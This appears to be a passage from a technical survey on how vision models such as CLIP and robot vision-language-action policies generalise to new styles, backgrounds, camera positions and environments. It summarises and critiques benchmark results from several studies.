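In all these experiments, the researchers knew which conditions the training data contained. Nobody knows in advance which conditions CLIP's web images cover, so CLIP may score well because it can generalise or because it trained on similar pictures.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these explanations by removing training images similar to the test images and training CLIP again. They used LAION-400M, a public web collection, which they cut to about 200 million images by removing near-duplicates, and added ImageNet's training images.

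To compare two pictures, they used the cosine similarity s between the embeddings that an existing CLIP model computes for them. For each test image t, they found its closest match in ImageNet's training set. They then deleted every LAION image x that was closer still:

delete x if s(t, x) > max s(t, z), over all ImageNet training images z

After this, the nearest training picture to any test image was no closer than it would be for a model trained on ImageNet. Here are the accuracies of the retrained models, in percent. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of ImageNet's classes, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other depictions:

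| Deleted images similar to | Number deleted | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 0 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.9 | 69.5 | 45.1 |
| ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 50.1 | 72.8 | 43.7 |
| Any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

CLIP's accuracy on the drawings fell by 5.4 points, to 89% of its original level, when similar pictures were removed from its training data. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy as CLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs would score only about 14% on the drawings. Close matches in the training data therefore explain a small part of CLIP's advantage.

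The ObjectNet result is good evidence that CLIP's score doesn't depend on near-copies of the test images, but it doesn't show how CLIP would do without any training photographs of objects in odd positions. LAION's closest matches to the ObjectNet photographs were about as close as ImageNet's, so the rule deleted only about one image in 750. It kept a photograph of an upturned chair, for example, unless the photograph was closer to a particular test image than ImageNet's best match was.

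### Removing a whole style

Deleting the closest matches to a set of drawings also leaves millions of other drawings in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the images remaining after the combined deletion were drawings, paintings or other renditions. The paper calls this domain contamination, meaning that the training data contains the style of the test pictures even if it contains none of the pictures themselves.

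To remove the whole style, they labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions. They kept only the images about which a classifier was most confident, which gave 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP models on 57 million images each time and changed only the mix. The scores are averages over several test sets, from which the team had also removed pictures in the wrong style:

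| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing less than a quarter of the photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by 0.7 points. The training sets in this comparison were the same size, and matching the test conditions accounted for most of the difference. Adding photographs also improved accuracy on renditions a little, but by far less per image than adding renditions did. The ratio between the first and last rows hardly changed when the team used smaller training sets, down to 4 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs would eliminate the problem.

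Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising beyond the training data. Their experiments support this for drawings and paintings. On photographs, including ObjectNet's, their model trained only on photographs was as robust, relative to its ImageNet accuracy, as one trained on ordinary LAION data. This doesn't show that the model generalises to new viewpoints or backgrounds, because nobody removed photographs with unusual viewpoints or backgrounds from the 57 million it was trained on.

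### Some of a style can be worse than none

A model may be trained on photographs of dogs and drawings of cats, but no drawings of dogs. This case falls between missing a few pictures and missing a whole style. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested it by training CLIP models from scratch on photographs plus chosen mixtures of clip art, sketches, paintings and other styles. They kept the total size of the training sets comparable and always tested on the same classes in the same style.

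For sketches, the accuracies were as follows:

| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of some other test labels | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of things outside the list of labels | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

The last row is the matched reference. Training on varied other styles closed 43% of the gap between photographs alone and this reference, and a good choice of sketches closed 70%. On clip art, the best model not trained on the tested classes in that style scored 27.6%, against 36.6% for the reference. CLIP can therefore combine a known class with a known style to some extent, but a model trained on that combination does clearly better.

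In the third row, adding sketches of some of the possible answers slightly lowered accuracy on the rest. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate the sketch style with the classes it had seen as sketches. When they used sketches of things that were not possible answers, this shortcut no longer helped and accuracy rose by 8.8 points. *PUG* found a similar effect when only a few animals appeared on the test backgrounds during training. The grid of vehicles and angles was less prone to this effect because each angle occurred with the same number of vehicles. By the same reasoning, a shop that photographs only its bestsellers from above might make its other products harder to recognise from above.

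Even varied training didn't close the gap for Quickdraw, a collection of very simple line drawings. One model recognised 50.7% of the drawings from classes it had seen in this style, but only 1.7% from classes it hadn't. It could learn to recognise such drawings, but what it learned from photographs didn't transfer to them. Removing the name of the style from the training captions didn't help. The neurons that mattered most for Quickdraw images overlapped less with those for other styles, so the model seems to have processed these drawings largely separately.

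This is compatible with the vehicle result, where separate networks did better, because that experiment separated two tasks, naming the object and judging its angle. Within the naming network, the most useful neurons responded to one vehicle at every angle. In the Quickdraw case, the model lacked neurons that responded to one class in every style. In both experiments, good results on new combinations were associated with features that stay the same when only the condition changes.

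### Animals against unusual backgrounds

A model can also fail on combinations that probably occur in its training data, if they are rare enough. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases with CounterAnimal, a test made of real photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations.

They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each kind of animal, threw out unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand, using labels such as snow, grass and water. They ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, on the photographs and kept the animals whose recognition accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the background that gave the highest accuracy became the easy group, and those with the background that gave the lowest became the hard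 group. The final set has 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures in the sky and 41.8% in trees.

The drop for that model is partly a product of the selection, since the test uses the groups on which it differed most. Results for other CLIP models are fairer. The last column shows how much the harder background reduces the odds of a right answer:

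| Model | Training images | Easy | Hard | Drop | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 points | 2.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 points | 2.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp, 1 billion | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 points | 2.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 points | 2.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 points | 2.4 |
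| ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points | 2.1 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 points | 2.1 |

Training on five times as much LAION data reduced the drop in accuracy by less than two percentage points, presumably because more of the same web data repeats the same link between polar bears and snow. Wang and colleagues found that larger models and more carefully selected data, such as DataComp, helped more, reducing the drop in percentage points by up to half. But the harder background still divides the odds of a correct answer by more than 2 for the best models in the table, so much of the apparent improvement comes from better recognition of the animals on any background.

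Models trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy on the hard group than CLIP models did. But Wang and colleagues chose the groups using a CLIP model's errors, much as ImageNet-A was built from photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The result therefore shows that CLIP has weaknesses that ImageNet models don't fully share, but it doesn't show that ImageNet models depend less on backgrounds in general.

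*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on misleading backgrounds can't be the only cause of the drop in the models it tested. Another likely cause is that the animal's appearance changes along with its surroundings. A vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree usually has them folded.

### Do the findings about CLIP conflict?

The measurements are compatible because each experiment withheld something different. The 2023 deletion removed close matches but left the styles in place, so CLIP could still learn from other drawings. The 2024 experiment removed nearly all the drawings, and accuracy on drawings fell by more than half. Kempf and colleagues suggest that their sketch experiment, which falls between the two, explains the 2023 result. On their account, CLIP kept most of its accuracy by combining what it learned from ordinary photographs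 of dogs with what it learned from drawings of other things. This is plausible but untested at that scale, and the 2023 deletion may also have left some less similar drawings of dogs in the training data.

CounterAnimal compares backgrounds within data much like CLIP's training data, without withholding anything from training. A polar bear on grass is probably rare in that data rather than absent. A model can therefore do well on a supposedly new style because it saw that style in training, and still do badly on an unusual pairing of object and background in ordinary photographs.

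The disagreement is over what counts as generalisation. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues took CLIP's remaining accuracy as evidence that it learns more general features from large and varied data. The 2024 paper explicitly disputes this and attributes much of the benefit to renditions in the training data. The distinction hardly matters to someone choosing a model to sort drawings, as long as the training data includes drawings, but it matters a great deal for a condition that nobody has photographed yet.

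None of these studies includes the equivalent experiment for viewpoint at web scale. A team could use a classifier to sort photographs by whether the object is upright or overturned. They could then train one CLIP model on tens of millions of photographs of upright objects only, train another on the same number with some overturned objects included, and test both on ObjectNet. A third training set could include overturned chairs but no overturned kettles, to test whether the model still recognises an overturned kettle.

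## How much do robots lose when the camera or the scene changes?

A classifier shown a kettle from a new angle still only has to output the label "kettle", but a robot policy has to determine where to move the gripper, and after the camera has moved, the same movement corresponds to a different image.

### Why a moved camera is harder for a policy

Many robot arms have an external camera that stands near the table and shows the whole scene, and a wrist camera that moves with the gripper. Developers often record all the training demonstrations with the external camera in one place. If someone later bumps that camera or mounts it a little higher, the policy may fail even though the robot, the objects and the task are the same.

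Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, describe what a policy should do in this case. Let s be the physical state of the robot and the objects, c₀ and c₁ two camera positions, and h(s, c) the resulting picture. With the same instruction and the same joint readings, a policy F should give the same action for both pictures:

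F(h(s, c₀)) = F(h(s, c₁))

Viewpoint invariance is harder to achieve for a robot policy than for a classifier. A classifier can ignore an object's position altogether, but a policy has to keep track of where a cup, for example, is in the room while removing only the camera's effect on the picture.

Suppose a camera looks straight down at a table, and a policy has learned that a cup to the right of the gripper in the picture means "move right". If someone turns the camera by 15 degrees about its line of sight, the whole picture turns too, and the policy's movement points 15 degrees off. On a reach of 30 cm, the gripper misses by

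2 × 30 × sin 7.5° = 7.8 cm

which is about the width of a mug. A policy that looked again after every small step could correct this error, because each step would still bring the gripper closer. But many policies plan a chunk of several movements from one picture. A policy may also have learned to link each spot in the picture with a spot on the table, in which case looking again would send it to the same wrong spot.

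A mug's outline can look the same whether the mug has turned or the camera has moved around it. The gripper has to reach to a different place if the mug has turned, because the handle has moved, but not if only the camera has moved. A policy can distinguish the two cases only from the rest of the picture, such as the table's edge and the robot's own arm.

A new background does not change how an object's position in the image relates to the movement the robot should make. As long as the policy can still pick out a cup, the same position in the image requires the same movement as before.

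### An early ranking on a real robot

Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, measured these effects one at a time. Their robot picked up named objects, such as a drinks can, from the top of a cabinet. Its policy had trained on more than 115,000 human demonstrations. The team covered the wall behind the cabinet or the cabinet top with patterned paper, shone coloured lamps on the scene, swapped the surrounding objects, or turned the robot's head, which holds the camera:

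| Change | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 91.7% |
| Background | 88.9% |
| Lighting | 83.3% |
| Surrounding objects | 80.6% |
| Table texture | 52.8% |
| Camera angle | 45.8% |

Each score for a changed condition comes from only 24 or 36 attempts. The standard error is about 8 points for table texture and 10 for camera angle, so either could be the harder of the two, but both were clearly harder than the other three changes.

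The same patterned paper lowered performance by 3 points on the wall and by 39 on the cabinet top, where the robot had to find and grasp things. The training data may explain part of this difference, since it had varied backgrounds but only three tables. It also had only one head angle. The ranking therefore reflects what the policy had seen in training as well as how hard each change is.

Xie and colleagues also built Factor World, a set of 19 simulated tasks with 11 adjustable factors, and measured seven of these on three tasks. New camera positions and object textures were the hardest, followed by new table textures and table positions. Background, lighting and surrounding objects were easier, as on the robot, although background was the hardest of the three in simulation rather than the easiest. The simulation therefore predicted a factor's rough difficulty better than its exact rank.

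The camera's place in such a ranking also depends on how far the camera moves. In Factor World, the loss roughly doubled as the team widened the range of camera positions from 2.5 to 7.5 cm in either direction. Training on more environments reduced the loss for every factor. The largest loss was about 40 points with 5 training environments and less than 10 with 100.

In the robot experiments, only 35.2% of the demonstrations were in-domain, meaning they came from the test setting. The rest showed other tasks, such as opening a fridge. A policy trained only on the in-domain demonstrations did about as well as one trained on the full collection under familiar conditions, but clearly worse under most changes. When the team cut the full collection to the size of the in-domain part, the resulting policy mostly matched the in-domain one, although it had seen far fewer examples of the tested skill.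 The exception was new surrounding objects, where it did much worse, at 44.4% against 75.0%.

### Ten policies in LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Many policies now succeed at more than 95% of them. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one property of these tasks at a time and tested ten vision-language-action models. They moved the external camera up to twice as far away, shifted it around or above the scene, or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. For the background, they put new textures on the walls, the floor or the tabletop. Here are the success rates of six of the models, in percent:

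| Policy | No change | Camera | Background | Light | Robot's starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 92.4 | 85.8 | 37.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, external camera only | 95.3 | 16.8 | 92.5 | 68.2 | 43.7 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 78.5 | 79.6 | 6.6 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 24.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 80.0 | 59.1 | 50.3 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 25.3 | 4.4 | 4.1 |

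OpenVLA-OFT lost 37 points when the camera moved but only 5 when the background changed. π0 lost 78 and 16 points, respectively. π0-fast, a version of π0 that encodes its actions differently, lost similar amounts in both cases, about 19 points with a moved camera and 18 with a new background, so even closely related policies can differ greatly.

Several models did even worse when the arm started in an unfamiliar pose, although the camera and the objects had not moved. This suggests that the policies had learned movements that begin from a particular position.

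Newer systems do better on average, but they still lose far more when the camera moves than when the background changes. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six released systems on the final LIBERO-Plus set of 10,030 tasks. The systems succeeded between 96.5% and 98.1% of the time on the ordinary LIBERO tasks, but averaged 58.3% with a moved camera and 87.8% with a new background. π0.5 scored 70.6% and 95.8%, compared with 13.8% and 81.4% for its predecessor, π0, on the same set. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the lowest camera score, 40.2%, and the highest score on the ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues list three of the six results as not yet fully verified.

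The six systems' scores on the ordinary test did not predict their robustness (rank correlation −0.37). This isn't good evidence against the pattern in *Accuracy on the Line*, because the ordinary scores were all near the maximum and within 1.6 points of one another, so the test hardly separated the systems.

Much of the performance lost when the camera changes seems to be due to the training data, since a version of OpenVLA-OFT scored 55.6% under camera changes and 92.8% after further training on varied scenes.

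### What the wrist camera contributes

OpenVLA-OFT with an external camera and a wrist camera kept 61% of its original success when the external camera moved, while the version without a wrist camera kept 18%. The wrist camera added only 1.8 points on ordinary tasks and made no difference with new backgrounds. In this test, it helped mainly by providing a familiar view, fixed to the gripper, when the external view changed.

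LIBERO-Plus never moves the wrist camera, so the 59.7% is for a robot with only one of its two views disturbed. Huang and colleagues adapted π0.5 to LIBERO without a wrist view so that it could not rely on an undisturbed camera. Its success rate fell from 91.1% with the usual camera position to 16.8% when the camera was moved. The released π0.5, which has both views, scored 70.6% in tests by Wang and colleagues, though the two versions also differ in training.

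Without the wrist view, π0.5 succeeded 1.1% of the time when the camera's distance changed, 13.2% when the camera moved around or above the scene and 45.7% when only its orientation changed. When the distance doubles, a cup that appeared 100 pixels from the centre of the image appears 50 pixels from it, and a policy that links pixels directly to places on the table will reach much too close to the centre. The order of the three scores also depends on the ranges tested, because the camera could move to twice its original distance but turn by no more than 10 degrees.

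A wrist camera is no guarantee of robustness. π0 has one and still fell to 15.8%.

Fei and colleagues also replaced the external view with black frames and left the wrist view intact. Three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of their attempts. With both views black, success fell to almost zero, so the models did need visual input. Changes of light did little harm to some models because the wrist view, which is close to the gripper, changed less. OpenVLA has no wrist view, and its success rate dropped from 76.5% to 4.4% under new lighting.

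### Finding the object or going to its usual place

A policy can succeed at a familiar task by going to where the object usually is. Several models performed only slightly worse when Fei and colleagues added unfamiliar objects to the scene, but much worse when the team moved the target object.

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested this more directly by putting a decoy object in the target's usual place. It compared three vision-language-action models (OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5) with three world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. With the decoy in the target's usual place, five of the six models succeeded only 4% to 22% of the time, and the gripper often touched only the decoy. The same five succeeded 80% to 95% of the time when a decoy merely shared the target's category, colour, shape or use.

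The models also did well when part or all of the target was hidden in the picture, averaging between 81% and 93% across these tests. Hiding the area around the gripper lowered the averages more, to between 16% and 72%. The models apparently use the picture more to steer the gripper than to find the target.

This makes the good results on new backgrounds harder to interpret, because a policy that goes to a remembered place has less need to separate the object from its background. A researcher would have to change the background and the object's position together to test whether the policy can do so.

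Some policies also make little use of the instruction. On one group of LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without any instruction. When Fei and colleagues changed the instructions, for example by asking for tomato sauce instead of the usual alphabet soup, success fell to almost zero. The policies usually carried on with the original task.

Scene changes that call for a different movement are harder for robots than changes of appearance. In *LIBERO-VPro*, policies succeeded only 25% to 30% of the time when an object's pose required them to adapt their actions, for example by first turning over an upside-down bowl.

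### When two changes occur together

Researchers disagree about whether two changes together do more harm than expected. Xie and colleagues compared the success rate under each pair of changes with the rate under the harder of the two alone. In Factor World, the two rates were within 6% of each other for 16 of 21 pairs. On the robot, the success rate was 52.8% with a new table texture, 55.6% when the background was also new, and 50.0% when the texture and surrounding objects were new.

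Fei and colleagues found that pairs did more harm than independence would predict. They ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times in each condition and computed a covariance from the success rates. Let s₀₀ be success with no change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ success with one change, s₁₁ success with both, and S the sum of all four. Their measure simplifies to

Δ = (s₁₁ s₀₀ − s₁₀ s₀₁) / S²

It is negative when the success rate with both changes is below s₁₀ s₀₁ / s₀₀. This threshold is close to the product that Abbas and Deny used for turned and resized objects. Fei and colleagues found consistently negative values.

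The two results conflict in simulation, because if a pair of changes is only as hard as the harder of the two, its success rate is higher than this product. Xie and colleagues' robot results can't show which is right. For a new table texture with a new background, the product is 52.8 × 88.9 / 91.7 = 51.2%, and the robot scored 55.6%, a difference well within the margin of error. The studies also used different policies, factors and sizes of change, so the effect may depend on all of these.

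### Old, missing and contradictory views

In the tests so far, every picture was up to date. On a real robot, a camera can lag, freeze or fail. *LIBERO-VPro* simulated such faults in one camera at a time while the other kept working. Its "outdated" tests include fixed delays, frozen pictures and replays of earlier ones. For a missing view, it removed the picture or replaced it with a constant image or a copy of the other view. Here are the success rates, in percent:

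| Policy | Both views normal | External view outdated | External view missing | Wrist view outdated | Wrist view missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0 | 37.2 | 43.2 | 10.9 | 15.3 |
| π0 | 92.5 | 32.9 | 48.8 | 21.2 | 7.6 |
| π0.5 | 97.2 | 21.4 | 43.3 | 19.7 | 2.2 |
| FastWAM | 98.8 | 21.7 | 19.7 | 12.4 | 0.6 |
| LingBot-VA | 97.0 | 55.8 | 40.6 | 13.3 | 1.4 |
| LaWAM | 98.5 | 10.0 | 0.9 | 23.3 | 35.0 |

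Five of the six policies depended more on the wrist view, and LaWAM depended more on the external one. An outdated external view harmed the three vision-language-action models more than a missing one, apparently because they acted on the old picture as if it were current. The three world-action models, in the last three rows, did better with an outdated external view than with none.

A robot policy can fail when it loses a camera view even if the remaining view shows enough to do the task. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 15.3% of the time when it lost its wrist view, but Fei and colleagues also tested a version trained with only the external view, and it succeeded 95.3% of the time on ordinary tasks. One external view is therefore enough for these tasks, and most of the loss probably comes from giving a two-camera policy an input that it never received in training.

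*LIBERO-VPro* also altered one view so that it contradicted the other. π0.5 succeeded 79.2% of the time when the views disagreed about the number of objects and 74.3% when they disagreed about an object's state. Success fell to 56.8% when an object appeared in only one view and to 52.5% when the views put it in different places. The higher scores don't necessarily mean that the policy resolved the contradiction, because an extra object in one view may leave the target where the policy expects it.

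LingBot-VA generates pictures that predict what its camera will show next, so it can also run on these instead of real ones. When it received one real picture and then only predicted ones, its success rate fell from 97.0% to 53.8%. On the longest tasks it fell to 22.0%, perhaps because errors in the predicted pictures had more time to build up.

### Colosseum V2 and the problem of low scores

The two Colosseum benchmarks test a wider range of tasks than LIBERO. *The Colosseum* (2024) compared five models on 20 simulated tasks, and its documentation lists 12 factors that a user can change. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) expanded the benchmark to 28 tasks and 19 kinds of change, with 200 attempts for every pairing of task and change. Sixteen of these tasks use one robot arm and 12 use two, and they range from lifting a cube to putting the cap on a pen.

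Morgan and colleagues compared π0.5 with ACT, a much smaller policy that had no previous training on robot or web data. They trained a separate version of each for one arm and for two, with 100 demonstrations per task:

| Policy | Success without changes | Average loss from visual changes |
|---|---|---|
| ACT, one arm | 29.2% | 28.6 points |
| ACT, two arms | 44.5% | 29.1 points |
| π0.5, one arm | 21.2% | 7.7 points |
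| π0.5, two arms | 12.6% | 9.9 points |

π0.5 lost far fewer points than ACT, but it also had less to lose. A policy that succeeds 12.6% of the time cannot lose 29 points. To limit this floor effect, Morgan and colleagues averaged the losses only over tasks with at least 10% success before any change, while the success rates in the table cover all tasks. One therefore can't divide the second column by the first to get a relative drop. The averages may also cover different tasks for each policy, since each had its own set of tasks above 10%.

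It would be fairer to compare relative drops on tasks that both policies can do. π0.5 may still be more robust, though the reported losses don't show by how much. Morgan and colleagues suggest that its training on web images helps.

Short training may also have lowered π0.5's scores. For the one-arm tasks, ACT was trained for 130,000 steps with 256 examples each, or about 33 million examples. π0.5 was trained for 500,000 steps with 4 examples each, or 2 million. Morgan and colleagues say these are standard settings for each kind of model, but the difference makes it hard to tell whether π0.5's low scores are due to the model or its training.

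The average loss also combines 11 visual changes, from the colour of an object to the position of the camera. If moving the camera caused a loss of 80 points and the other ten changes caused none, the average loss would be 7.3 points. An average of 8 to 10 points is therefore consistent with the large losses from camera changes in LIBERO-Plus.

### Does simulation predict what happens on hardware?

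Morgan and colleagues rebuilt five of the one-arm tasks with a physical robot. They trained one ACT policy on 60 demonstrations per task and tested it without changes and with six changes, making 20 attempts for each of the 35 pairings of task and condition. Across these pairings, the best straight line between simulation and hardware was

success in simulation = 0.86 × success on hardware + 15.1

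On the fitted line, a task with 40% success on hardware has about 49.5% success in simulation. The fit has an R² of 0.49, so it accounts for about half of the variation. Some of the remaining scatter is noise, because a 50% score from 20 attempts has a standard error of 11 points. But some of the agreement between hardware and simulation may arise only because the same tasks are hard in both, and such agreement is weak evidence about the effect of a new background.

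To make tasks comparable, Morgan and colleagues divided each score by the score for the same task without changes. These relative scores differed by an average of 12.3 percentage points between simulation and hardware. If a policy keeps 80% of its success in simulation after a change, an error of that size would mean it keeps about 68% or 92% on hardware. Simulation is therefore accurate enough to tell a harmless change from a disastrous one, but not to rank two mild changes.

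The check covers one policy and five tasks, so it can't show whether simulation would rank two policies correctly. It also didn't test a moved camera. Five of the six changes were to the object's size and the colours of the object, background, table and light. The sixth was removing the instruction, which has little effect on ACT in simulation anyway.

*LIBERO-VPro* added 200 attempts on a physical arm, using π0.5 and LaWAM on two tasks. In one, the robot picked up an object and placed it elsewhere, and in the other, it only moved an object across the table. Here are the success rates for π0.5, in percent:

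| Condition | Pick and place | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 100 |
| External view black | 0 | 10 |
| Target hidden in external view only | 30 | 0 |
| Decoy in the target's usual place | 10 | 0 |
| External view delayed | 20 | 100 |

Each figure comes from ten attempts, so the true success rate could be as high as about 31% when the score is 0%, and as low as 69% when it is 100%. The large drops are still clear, and LaWAM showed similar ones. Removing the external view reduced success even more on hardware than in simulation, where π0.5 had still succeeded 43% of the time. A delay had no visible effect on π0.5 in the shorter task, perhaps because it needed fewer corrections along the way.

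These attempts didn't include a moved camera either, so the hardware evidence on cameras comes from other studies. Besides Xie and colleagues' robot results, *CoRe-VLA* (2026) reports that success on five real-robot tasks fell substantially as the external camera moved farther from its usual position. Huang and colleagues trained a policy on demonstrations that three external cameras recorded at once, then ran it with one camera and no wrist view. With ordinary training, it succeeded in 80 of 90 attempts from the three familiar positions and 48 of 90 from three new ones.

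The loss depended on how precise the movement had to be. From the new positions, the policy closed a laptop lid in 26 of 30 attempts and put a battery in a box in 17 of 30, but it took headphones off a stand in only 5 of 30. It must have removed the headphones in at least 20 of 30 attempts from the familiar positions to reach its total of 80 successes there, so the task's difficulty alone does not explain the failures. Most headphone failures from the new positions happened close to contact, where the new views hid the thin headband and a small error in the angle of approach was enough to spoil the grasp.

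## What makes robot policies work in new places and from new camera positions?

A developer can prepare a robot policy for a new kitchen by training it in many other kitchens, or correct for one known change, such as a moved camera, while the robot is running. Training in many places doesn't require anyone to know how the next one will differ. But recording demonstrations takes time, so it matters which kind of variety helps most.

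### More rooms or more demonstrations?

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) varied the number of rooms, objects and demonstrations separately and measured the results in more than 15,000 runs on a physical robot. People recorded the demonstrations using a hand-held gripper with a camera attached, so they could work in ordinary rooms without bringing a robot. In one task, the robot picks up a bottle, tips it over a mug and sets it down on a coaster. In the other, it places a computer mouse on a mouse pad.

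For the main experiment, the team recorded 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different object in each, and kept about 110 per environment after filtering out bad recordings. They trained policies on between 1 and 32 of these environment-object pairs, using all or only some of the demonstrations. Each policy then made 40 attempts in eight new environments with new objects. Testers gave up to 3 points for each step without knowing which policy was running, and the score is the share of the maximum points. Here are the scores for training sets that all contain about 450 demonstrations:

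| Environment-object pairs | Demonstrations per pair | Pouring | Placing the mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 112 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | about 56 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | about 28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | about 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Because the total number of demonstrations stays the same, the improvement must come from variety. More demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With eight pairs, the mouse score rose from 0.40 to 0.62 when the number of demonstrations per pair went from about 14 to 28, but using all the demonstrations gave only 0.56. In a larger collection with 16 environments and 64 objects, going from 800 to 6,400 demonstrations changed the mouse score from 0.66 to 0.63.

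A simpler problem suggests why. Suppose someone estimates an average from M rooms with K measurements in each. If B is the variance between rooms and W the variance within a room, the variance of the estimate is

B/M + W/(MK)

More measurements per room shrink only the second term. With B = 1, W = 10, 8 rooms and 14 measurements in each, the variance is 0.21. Taking eight times as many measurements in the same rooms lowers it to 0.14, while taking 14 in each of 32 rooms lowers it to 0.05. A policy does much more than estimate an average, but it faces a similar limit. A hundred demonstrations on one table can teach it the movement well but provide no evidence about other tables.

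New rooms also seem to be harder than new objects. After training on eight objects in one room, the policies scored about 0.8 with new objects in that room. After training on one object in eight rooms, they scored 0.69 on the pouring task and 0.60 on the mouse task in new rooms. The scores come from separate rounds of testing, so the exact difference is uncertain.

Varied demonstrations worked only with a pretrained vision model. The policies processed images with DINOv2, and all of its parameters were updated during training. This setup scored 0.90 on the pouring task, compared with 0.03 for a network of the same size without pretraining and 0.00 for DINOv2 with its parameters frozen.

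### What the power law predicts

Lin and colleagues describe the benefit of variety with a power law. They define the gap as 1 minus the score and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the gap against the logarithm of the number of pairs, n. For the mouse task, the fit to their six scores is

gap = 1.263 × n^(−0.683)

Each doubling of n multiplies the gap by 2^(−0.683), or 0.62, so it removes 38% of the remaining gap. To reach a score of 0.99, the gap has to shrink to 0.01, which requires

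n = (1.263 / 0.01)^(1/0.683) ≈ 1,190

The team's own prediction is 1,191 pairs. At the 50 demonstrations per pair that they recommend, this would mean about 60,000 demonstrations.

The prediction is for 37 times the largest number of pairs the team tested, and the line doesn't fit especially well even within the tested range. For a single pair it predicts a gap of 1.26, although the gap can't exceed 1. Between 16 and 32 pairs, the measured gap fell from 0.21 to 0.08, much faster than the line predicts. If it kept falling at that rate, about 140 pairs would be enough. If some failures are unrelated to variety, for instance because the gripper can't hold a very flat mouse, no number of pairs would be enough. The team acknowledge that the gap may have such a floor but consider six points too few to estimate it.

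Their practical advice depends much less on the exact formula. They recommend about 32 environments, with one object and 50 demonstrations in each. To test this on new tasks, four people spent an afternoon recording demonstrations of folding a towel and unplugging a charger. In eight new environments, the resulting policies succeeded in 87.5% of attempts at folding and 90% at unplugging. The success rates were 85% for pouring and 92.5% for the mouse task.

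The average for pouring includes one environment where the robot succeeded in only two of five attempts. This is weak evidence that the environment was particularly difficult. If the true success rate were 85% everywhere, the robot would do that badly in at least one of eight environments about 19% of the time.

The experiment shows that a policy can learn to work in new rooms. The robot's only camera sits on its wrist, matching the camera on the hand-held gripper, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the camera moves relative to the robot.

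### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested two-armed, wheeled robots on household tasks that take longer and involve more decisions than moving a mouse. The robots put dishes in a sink, stored items in a drawer, put laundry in a basket and made a bed. The model controlling them had trained on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in its first training phase came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and captioned web images.

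To measure the effect of variety, the team trained versions on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations, with the same number of distinct examples for each version. They tested all versions in mock kitchens and bedrooms that weren't in the training data. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as a control whose training data included the test homes.

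The control serves as a matched model, so varied training had closed almost all of the gap caused by the homes being new. The robot could still fail for other reasons, and Black and colleagues mention cabinets that are hard to open and spills hidden by the robot's own arm.

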